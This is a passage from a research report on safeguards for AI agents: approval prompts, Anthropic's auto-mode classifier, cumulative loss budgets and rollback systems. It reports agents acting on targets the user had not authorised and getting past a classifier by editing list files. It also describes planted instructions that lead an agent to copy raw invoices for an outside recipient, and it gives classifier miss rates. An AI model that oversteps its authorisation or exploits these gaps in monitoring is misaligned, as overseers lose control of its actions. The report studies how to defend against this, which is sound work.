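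The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If they all came from one matching rule with a 1 percent chance of being bad, the chance of any error among four merges would be 1 percent instead of 3.9 percent, but a bad rule would make all four merges wrong. A reviewer who found the first wrong merge plausible would probably approve the rest.

### Recognising commit points and enforcing the check

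*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system whose developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible to decide which actions need approval. Uploading a file always needs a person's approval, and scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button is a "maybe", so a language model decides whether to ask the user. If an agent merged records by clicking through a website, the protection would depend on whether the model correctly identified what each button did. Wrongly labelling an action "never" is worse, because the action then runs without any check.

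Developers can reduce such misses by labelling more actions as irreversible, but this brings back some of the burden of approving everything. In a replay of recorded agent runs, Waghmare and Sufi found that rules that accounted for outside exposure covered more of the actions that needed approval, but also led to slightly more requests about harmless ones.

Even a correctly placed review can fail if nothing ties the approval to the action. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann et al., 2026) describes how this happens. The agent may have the password or access key for the action and carry it out without approval, the material may change after the reviewer has seen it, or the work may take a route where the designers placed no review.

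Their solution is to give the access key only to a separate program, which checks the approval just before it acts. The program confirms that the steps taken included the required review, that the rules have not changed since the work began, and that the item is exactly the one the reviewer approved. If the system reuses an earlier approval, the circumstances must match those in which it was given. Suppose a person approves the merge of two customer records and a colleague then edits one of them. If the approval covers the contents of both records, the program would block the merge and require a new review.

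Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on synthetic plans and on 271,035 records of past work such as code reviews and translations. These tests show that the checks are feasible, but not that they prevent harm in a working system. The design also fails if the agent can obtain the access key another way, and the researchers note that programming agents often run commands where they can access the user's keys.

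*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows built with n8n, a program for connecting software services, and found that only 2.78 percent had a person review the model's output before an outside action.

### Harm that builds up from small steps

A serious objection to reviewing only commit points is that harm can build up from steps that are individually harmless or easy to reverse. For example, an agent might change 300 delivery addresses and record every old value, so that anyone could reverse a single change in seconds. But if the agent used an outdated source, the firm may send a day's parcels to the wrong addresses before anyone notices.

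The usual response is to set a cumulative limit on the total effect of many actions. For example, the firm could let the agent change 20 addresses and then require a person to check a sample before the agent continues. But a simple count gives a corrected address and a merged record the same weight.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a limit on the loss likely to remain after all possible recovery. Before each action, a program outside the agent's control estimates this loss and adds it to a running total shared by all the agents. If the total would exceed the budget, the program blocks the action or refers it for approval.

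Mohammadi tested the idea in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents, each of which could spend up to $50,000 per order, in a firm willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a rise in prices led many agents to buy at once, every order stayed within its individual limit, but the firm's losses averaged 2.4 times what it was willing to risk. With 1,000 agents, losses reached 48 times that amount. The shared budget kept losses within the firm's limit in all 300 runs. A simpler safeguard, which stopped all the agents once losses reached the firm's limit, worked almost as well if it detected losses instantly. When detection was delayed, losses reached 2.2 times the limit because the orders had already gone through.

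The budget allowed only 14 percent of the purchases in the sudden rush, so it also blocked orders that the firm might have wanted. It protects the firm only if the estimates are right. When the program counted half the correct amount against the budget, losses exceeded the limit in 32 percent of runs. When agents passed off final payments as refundable, this rose to 77 percent. Losses also exceeded the limit in 59 percent of runs when a rush made all purchases harder to recover at the same time, because the program had estimated the loss from each purchase separately.

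A limit on totals does not help when the problem lies in how steps combine. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient and tool are permitted and the file's name looks ordinary, so only the earlier copying step shows that the request breaks the user's instruction.

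In one experiment, people approved 55 percent of forbidden requests when they saw only a short description, and 32.5 percent when they also saw the instructions and the log. A display that stated the combined effect of the steps lowered approval to 24.2 percent, although this further drop could be due to chance. A reviewer at a commit point therefore needs to see the history of the action as well as the action itself.

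### Where errors enter long runs

The best place for a review also depends on when agents go wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question answering and programming. Claude, an AI model, read each run in full and recorded where the first error that led to the failure occurred, what evidence against it was available, and which controls could have acted on it. The researchers did not measure whether human readers would agree with these records. In 88 runs, they could compare the step Claude identified with a human label for the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step of each other in 52 of them.

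The errors occurred early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through the run, and most were wrong decisions or invented facts. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind it.

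Claude judged that an independent reviewer who read the neglected evidence could have addressed the error in 74 percent of runs. Setting the task's goals and limits in writing at the start could have addressed it in 67 percent, and checking the agent's beliefs against its surroundings in 43 percent. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the systems with these controls, and none of the runs changed an outside system, so the study provides no direct evidence about irreversible actions.

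Nearly two thirds of the runs also came from a group with a short median length, about nine steps, where 18 percent of the way through is the second step. Nobody knows whether the same proportion holds for a run of 500 calls. If it did, the typical error would enter at about call 90, when the agent in the duplicate-records example might still be comparing records. A review at the end of that sub-task could then catch the error before any merge, while a reviewer who saw only one proposed merge at a time would be less likely to notice that the matching rule was wrong.

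## Experiments on people and classifiers approving single actions

The catch rates in the earlier calculation, 13.6 percent for human testers and 89 percent for an automatic check, come from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would stop asking most users to approve each action. In the new default, called auto mode, a second AI model, known as a classifier, decides which of the agent's actions to allow and which to block. According to Anthropic's documentation, newer versions of Claude Code start all interactive terminal sessions in auto mode unless the user or firm has chosen otherwise.

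### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where they approved or rejected permission requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

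The published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rarely caught what the classifier missed. They blocked 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If both had to approve each command, the catch rate would rise from 89.0 percent with the classifier alone to 89.6 percent.

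The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many. A person approving every call in the duplicate-records job would reach the fiftieth prompt a tenth of the way through.

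Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 percent figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how it decided when to show the command. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly those who clicked fastest, part of the drop reflects that difference between the groups rather than fatigue.

With this many testers, chance could plausibly move the 13.6 percent by only about two percentage points in either direction. The study's design is a larger source of uncertainty. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, since it also reports that teams using auto mode produce about 25 percent more code submissions. The testers may have been less careful than a developer at work because they had no project of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated,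 so it is hard to say whether the figure is too high or too low.

The commands were also clearly dangerous. Both people and the classifier would probably do worse on a merge that looks routine but joins the wrong two customer records. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few dozen, the study tested the classifier on only a few dozen problems, however many testers took part.

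The study also counted only dangerous commands, so an approver that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The results therefore don't show how often the testers or the classifier would stop harmless work.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026, all of which its safety systems had already flagged for review. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

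### How the classifier decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. Rules that the user has written to forbid an action, or to require a prompt for it, apply first, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens to the remaining actions:

- Tools that only read or search run without a check, as do actions that the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
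- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, on the grounds that developers can review them later through version control, the software that records changes to code.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the starting of subagents.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot bias the classifier toward approving an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because files and web pages may contain misleading instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

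The drawback is that the classifier cannot check the facts behind an action. In the duplicate-records job, it would receive the request to remove duplicates and a command to merge two numbered records. The names and birth dates that distinguish a father from his son would be in the search results, which the classifier does not receive. Anthropic has since given it some information about the environment in which an action runs. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, the classifier now receives the current state of the code repository.

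The check has two steps. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the first step, so the slower reasoning is rarely necessary.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. One group covers destruction and irreversible loss, such as overwriting a project's shared history, deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal data outside. The other groups cover weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The classifier is instructed to judge what a command would do in practice. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the script's contents.

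The classifier then checks for exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose counts as unauthorised until the user authorises it. A request to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them from the shared server. By this standard most sub-decisions are unauthorised, but the classifier stops them only if they also match a blocking rule.

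When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and instructed to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

### Error rates on real actions

Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from the work of the company's employees. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had tried to help by doing something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

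| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First step alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first step flagged. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the classifier would wrongly stop about 2 calls in a run of 500, and the agent can usually find another way. The damage from a missed dangerous action may be permanent, so a firm whose main worry is irreversible actions might prefer the stricter first step and accept more interruptions.

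The 17 percent miss rate is only a rough estimate because it comes from a sample of 52 actions, about 9 of which were missed. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent.

The way Anthropic collected the 52 actions adds uncertainty. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no overreach that everyone overlooked. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first step and compare classifier designs, so the results may look better than they would on new cases.

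In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For instance, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code), and the agent overwrites the project's history, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

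This kind of mistake could be common in staged systems, where a person has already approved a plan. Approval of "merge duplicate records" looks like consent to every merge, including one that wrongly combines a father's record with his son's.

### Independent tests of the classifier

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that left the executing agent the same kind of choice as an approved plan does. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computer system where other people's jobs have similar names. The researchers wrote 128 such requests to cancel jobs, delete stored files, delete code branches or restart services. A fixed rule determined which targets each request authorised.

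The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were on targets the user had not authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 (81 percent) through. The agent finished 32.8 percent of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7 percent with no permission checks.

Part of the 81 percent comes from the exemption for file edits. The simulated environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent could not find the usual delete command, it edited the list instead, and these edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. In a real cloud store, editing a local list would usually delete nothing, so the benchmark probably exaggerates the problem. But some organisations control servers and data pipelines through such files, and editing them can have the same effect as running a command.

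Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it allowed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70.3 percent) and blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (31.9 percent). It missed a larger share of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target than when it covered a wide range, although differences between the tasks explain some of that gap. A command against one wrong target looks routine, and so would a single wrong merge.

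Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. They tested only one model, in simulated environments, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since April 2026. A model also judged which actions were unauthorised, though a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases. Even so, the experiment shows that the miss rate depends strongly on the task, since a classifier that stops 89 percent of obviously dangerous commands can still miss most actions that are unauthorised only because of their target.

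*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, used 682 programming tasks in which the obvious approach causes harm, such as lost data or a leaked password. In 275 of them, planted instructions also try to mislead the agent. Harm occurred in 19.7 percent of tasks without any approval and 14.8 percent with auto mode, but the share of tasks that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4 to 44.0 percent. The test used auto mode's rules and two-step process with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result is better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's own product. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the runs without approval used a different agent program.

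Wu and colleagues also tested commands that look harmless but run a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Auto mode reduced the share of these tasks that ended in harm only from 71.6 to 62.7 percent. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command, but a harmless tool. An approver based on the same OpenAI model, which read the whole conversation, reduced harm to 17.6 percent, but it also blocked the command in 61.8 percent of the safe twins. Being stricter did not help it distinguish the harmful tasks from their safe twins, because they differed in code it had not seen.

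People who read only the command have the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

### How people do under other conditions

People can do much better than 13.6 percent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them. Yan compared three ways of deciding:

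| Who decides | Requests per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passes some actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules that the person set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model in the second arrangement referred all seven overreaching actions to people, who then approved 46.1 percent of them. Perfect detection therefore prevented only about half the overreach. Claude Code's auto mode initially avoids this by returning a block to the agent instead of asking the user, who decides only if blocks accumulate.

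The advance rules did worst because people mostly didn't decide in advance. For each type of action, such as deleting or spending, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching requests. Yan assigned some participants in this group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

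Not all these approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many travellers would welcome it. Twelve of the 34 also approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which is harder to defend. However, no real file could be lost, and the session took only about 11 minutes.

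Several differences could explain why Yan's participants blocked so much more than Anthropic's testers. They read plain-language descriptions instead of shell commands and faced at most 18 requests, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. People who see a bad request every few minutes have more reason to keep checking than people who see one in a whole session. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people denied more forbidden requests when they saw more context, which suggests that what the screen shows also matters. The 13.6 percent catch rate therefore applies to one kind of prompt and setting, both of which a designer can change.

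Reducing the number of requests did not by itself make Yan's participants more careful. Those who saw 10 requests blocked slightly less overreach than those who saw 18. Eighteen quick decisions are probably too few to tire anyone, so this result doesn't contradict the argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that tired reviewers miss more.

Most of the other evidence on approval fatigue is observational. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code submitted by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. The approval rate for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, and the agents' submissions did not become smaller. Fatigue would explain this pattern, but so would reviewers learning which tasks an agent does well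 and giving it more of those.

Software practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Approving the same kind of request many times is therefore weak evidence that a user trusts such requests.

### Human review of high-stakes changes

Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its earlier account, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. It meant the mode mainly for users who would otherwise run the agent with no checks.

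The advice is compatible with a 13.6 percent catch rate if the reviewer is responsible for the system and examines a few important changes. None of these experiments tested such a reviewer. Anthropic's testers saw many prompts and Yan's participants saw few, but neither group had anything at stake. The case for human review of the most serious actions therefore rests on the plausible but unmeasured assumption that people are much more careful when they are responsible for the system and have few decisions to make.

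A firm can follow this advice without giving up auto mode, because a rule that requires a prompt applies before the classifier. In the duplicate-records job, it could require a person's approval only for the merging tool and let the searches and comparisons run without interruption. But with 100 merges to approve, the reviewer would again face enough prompts for fatigue to matter.

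## Experiments on undoing what an agent has done

People and classifiers both miss some harmful actions, so the damage also depends on whether anyone can undo them. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on files, code repositories, databases and web forms. They first sorted agents' tools by what it would take to recover from their effects.

### Five classes of recovery

The classification has three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, authority to write it back and no outside exposure. Changes that fail any of these fall into the more serious classes, R2 to R4.

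| Class | What recovery takes | Matching kind of action | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Read-only | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Reversible | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Compensable | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | No single match | Ask every time |
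| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists | Irreversible | Never act without explicit permission |

R3 spans more than one of the four kinds of action that Zhai and colleagues use. It includes both actions that only an administrator can reverse and failures that would take unlimited effort to repair, which would be irreversible for most firms.

A tool's most serious effect determines its class, and the classifier treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4. Sending content to an outsider is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message, because the recipient may have read it. But if a notification is only a side effect of another change, the class depends on that change. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every notification as a disclosure would rate some tools as harder to undo.

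A firm can move some actions into R1 by first saving a copy of the earlier state. The classifier then assigns R1 only if there is confirmation that the copy exists, and otherwise assigns the stricter class. It does not make the copy or check that the copy is complete.

The researchers applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that supply tools to agents. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change something are therefore in R4, the irreversible class. This is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8 percent of agents' actions are irreversible, because that estimate counts how often agents act, not how many tools they have. The researchers also labeled cautiously, classing each tool by the broadest effect it can have.

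Sufi re-rated 148 of the tools and matched only 75 of the labels. Most of the disagreement was about the middle classes. He agreed with 28 of the 34 sampled R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. He moved 15 of the R1 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The sample overrepresented the middle classes. If each class's rate of agreement in the sample held across all 536 tools, about 74 percent of the labels would match.

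The R1 result is still a problem, because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking. But the result is weak evidence of which label is right. Waghmare and Sufi do not present the AI-assisted ratings as independent agreement.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets tool developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, among other things. When the researchers translated these marks into their classes, 118 of 481 tools got a different class from the one the researchers had assigned. The marks cannot express that an action is compensable. If a firm required approval for R2 and above, the two sets of labels would differ on 61 tools. Twenty would need approval only under the researchers' labels, and 41 only under the developers' marks.

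### Restoring a file that someone else has edited

In the file experiment, the researchers simulated an agent's edit to a text file and tried three ways of undoing it. The first restored a saved copy of the whole file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tried to remove only the agent's changes. The researchers tested each method on four versions of the text in four situations, for a total of 48 observations.

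| Situation | Restore the saved copy | Restore only an unchanged file | Remove only the agent's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No change made | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | No change made | No change made |
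| No saved copy available | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld |

Restoring the saved copy erased a colleague's work every time there was later work for it to erase, which was in 8 of the 48 observations. The two more careful methods never erased a colleague's work, but they sometimes left the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix. The results were the same for all four versions of the text, but these differed only in their characters and line endings, so they provide little more evidence than a single version would.

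### Code repositories and databases

The researchers next ran six existing tools in 16 scenarios, with two sets of test data for each. Some scenarios used Git, a version control program that records changes in sets called commits. Git's soft reset command undid an ordinary commit completely, as far as the researchers measured.

The reset failed when the agent had committed in the middle of merging two branches. It restored the files and the project's history, but not the markers Git uses to recognize that a merge is under way. A user who then committed the files again could record them as an ordinary change, with no link to the other branch. Waghmare and Sufi had classed commits as restorable, and they conclude that the label needs a condition. Another recovery method might still restore the markers.

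Undoing "the last commit" also failed when a colleague had committed something after the agent. The command removed the colleague's commit from the current history and kept the agent's. The colleague's file was still on disk, so the work survived. In the test, checking that the agent's commit was still the latest one prevented the mistake.

The other scenarios used SQLite, a small database program. Deleting a table that an agent had created normally returned the database to its earlier state. If the table numbered its rows automatically, however, SQLite kept an empty bookkeeping table. The leftover table is usually harmless, but it means that creating such a table is compensable rather than exactly reversible.

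The failure was more serious when someone had added a row to the new table. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact earlier state but destroyed that row. A test that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a successful recovery. The researchers argue that such tests should also check whether later legitimate work has survived.

Undoing an update worked better when the repair restored the old value only if the current value was still the one the agent had written. This preserved a colleague's edit to another row, and if the colleague had changed the same row, the repair did nothing. In the duplicate-records job, a firm could use the same rule to correct wrong telephone numbers without overwriting any that customers had since updated.

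A full repeat gave identical results, as expected from programs that run the same commands on the same data. The researchers chose the scenarios to test particular claims about recovery, so the share that failed does not indicate how often undoing fails in practice. All later edits came one after another, so the experiments did not test what happens if a colleague changes a record while the repair is running.

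### Drafts in a browser

In the browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text in an editor that allows formatting. When the user instead opened the address again, the complete draft came back only if the page had saved every change on the user's computer. A page that had saved only the first edit restored that earlier version.

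These differences may come from how the browsers were run rather than from the browsers themselves. The researchers ran Chromium and Firefox without a visible window and controlled them through software, but operated Safari through its normal desktop menus. The tests also used a local form, so they don't show what a website that stores drafts on its own server would recover.

### Replaying recorded runs

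An agent could use the classes to decide when to ask for approval. To estimate the effect, Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ²-bench. The agents were based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, the material the agent read contained instructions planted to misdirect it. The other 1,209 were benign.

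The researchers compared a session guard with a simple read/write rule, which requires approval before every action that changes something. The guard uses the recovery classes and also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats a call that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

The planted instructions succeeded in 47 runs. In 29 of these, the researchers could identify the action that carried them out.

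| Rule | Identified attack actions sent for approval | Approval requests in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The session guard caught 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, with only nine more requests in the benign runs. All 11 catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way of sending data out, and the guard did no better than the rule without that assumption.

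The net increase of nine requests, or 0.5 percent, was also uneven across settings. All 11 extra attack actions occurred in simulated workplace chat, where the guard raised the number of benign requests from 34 to 47. It made four fewer requests in another simulated office setting, and the two rules made the same number everywhere else. A firm whose agents work mainly in chat could therefore see over a third more requests.

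Saving copies of files hardly reduced the number of benign requests. The researchers simulated a system that saved a file before the agent added text to it, so that the addition would count as restorable. This removed one of the 1,904 requests.

The replay shows only when each rule would have triggered a request for approval. Nobody answered the requests, and the experiments on approval suggest that people would have approved many of the harmful actions. A refusal could also have changed what the agent did next. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not claim that the rules reduce real harm.

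### How common rollback is in research

The recovery experiments used a separate procedure for each tool. An agent that runs shell commands can change its environment in too many ways for this to be practical, so other researchers have built systems that save the whole environment or record how to compensate for each step.

Systems that can undo what an agent has done are rare in the research literature. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions based on faulty stored information, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

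The 27 works cover several operations, such as correcting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect outside the system. The last is the rarest, according to Ding and colleagues. They call their counts scoping estimates rather than a census, but they deliberately searched for work on rollback and related subjects, so an oversight is unlikely to explain why they found so little.

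### Saving the environment quickly

An agent's working environment includes its files and the memory of the programs it is running. If a system restores only the files, a running program may still hold the contents of a file that no longer exists. If it restores only the memory, the program may continue with files that have changed since its memory was saved.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) describe *DeltaBox*, a sandbox that restores program memory and files together. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's effects away from real systems. DeltaBox can save its state quickly because very little changes between steps. In the programming tasks they examined, a step changed an average of 12.2 percent of the program memory and about 0.005 percent of the files.

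DeltaBox stores file changes in layers. To save a state, it freezes the current layer and adds an empty one on top for later changes. To roll back, it switches to the layers that belonged to the chosen state. For memory, it keeps a frozen duplicate of the running program. The duplicate and the running program share memory until one of them changes part of it, so most of the memory doesn't need to be copied. DeltaBox does this work while the agent waits for the language model to answer.

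In replays of recorded programming work, DeltaBox took an average of 10.83 milliseconds to save and 1.86 milliseconds to roll back. E2B, an existing sandbox that saves an entire virtual machine, took 1,072 and 425 milliseconds. Saving after each of 500 tool calls would take about 5 seconds with DeltaBox and almost 9 minutes with E2B. The job itself takes about 17 minutes, so saving after every call could be impractical with E2B.

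Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox for running and training agents that try many solutions to a problem and return to the promising ones. They measured its speed and whether it restored the environment correctly, but not whether it prevents harm. In the tested design, rollback restores the task's files and the agent's processes but leaves the operating system's kernel and the network connection as they are. It does not undo changes on remote systems.

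### Letting the agent go back

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better work when they can return to an earlier state. The system saves the agent's context and the files in its working folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent thinks it is stuck, it can choose a saved state and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context, adds the note to the context, and lets the agent continue.

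The researchers tested it on 82 long engineering tasks they had adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task had between 5 and 12 requirements, which the agent could not see in advance as a checklist. When the agent submitted its work, a program reported the first requirement that the work failed. A run ended in failure if five consecutive submissions failed the same requirement.

One task shows why returning to an earlier state can work better than repairing the damage. The agent had to fix a software library for astronomical images and make a catalogue of test files, including six that were deliberately damaged. It fixed the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent without rollback created new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started from the beginning after each failure got the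 originals back every time but lost its repairs to the library, and it had not finished after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and completed the task.

Over all 82 tasks, the model GPT-5.4 completed 62.2 percent without rollback and 87.8 percent with it. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered:

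| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context restored, but not the files | 43.9% |
| Files restored, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Both restored, but no note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's context without its files was considerably worse than having no rollback. The agent lost its record of the failed attempt, but the changes from that attempt were still in its folder. This supports the distinction that Zhai and colleagues draw between an agent's context and its effects on the world. Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since in the researchers' main comparison only about three quarters of the combinations of task, model and method had the same outcome in all three runs.

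AgentRewind also helped agents that had already failed. The researchers made two new attempts from the end of each of 50 failed runs, one with rollback and one without. Agents recovered in 15 of the 50 attempts with rollback (30 percent) and 4 of the 50 without it (8 percent).

The benefit was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. The researchers' own benchmark may favour rollback more because its tasks contain many operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, such as deleting a column of data, though the researchers checked that every task can be solved without rollback.

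In all these tests, the agent learned from outside feedback that something was wrong. AgentRewind relies on such feedback to recognise that an agent is stuck, but an agent that has wrongly merged a father's record with his son's may receive none. By the time a customer complains, the agent may have finished the job. Zhuang and colleagues restore only the working folder, so a rollback would not undo a merge in HubSpot.

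### Cancelling earlier steps

When a system cannot restore the outside world, it may be able to compensate for what the agent did there. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply database sagas to groups of AI agents. If a step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order:

*C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂, …, *C*₁.

In one example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. They book the flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and the flight home. If the Cologne hotel has no rooms, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight out, then replans the affected part of the trip. To do this, it needs the confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines, prices and a record of which bookings depend on each other. It stores these outside the agents' contexts because an agent may lose track of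 them during a long task.

Chang and Geng describe the result as a coherent return to the original state, but in their example the traveller pays cancellation fees and ends up with less money. Cancelling everything can also be wasteful if booking another hotel would have solved the problem, which is one reason the system tracks how the bookings depend on each other.

The evidence that SagaLLM works is weak. The researchers examined two planning problems, a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, each with and without a disruption. They compared SagaLLM with four models that were available in March 2025 and are now well behind the best. The comparison consists of worked examples, with no real bookings and no measured rate of recovery. The paper's rating of SagaLLM's consistency as "guaranteed" describes the design rather than a test result.

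Any compensating system has to identify which actions took effect before it can decide which to cancel, and the examples show that a model can get this wrong. In the wedding problem, a driver reached the airport at 12:40. After a report of heavy traffic arrived at 1:00, the model DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which the driver set off for the airport at 1:05.

### Paying twice

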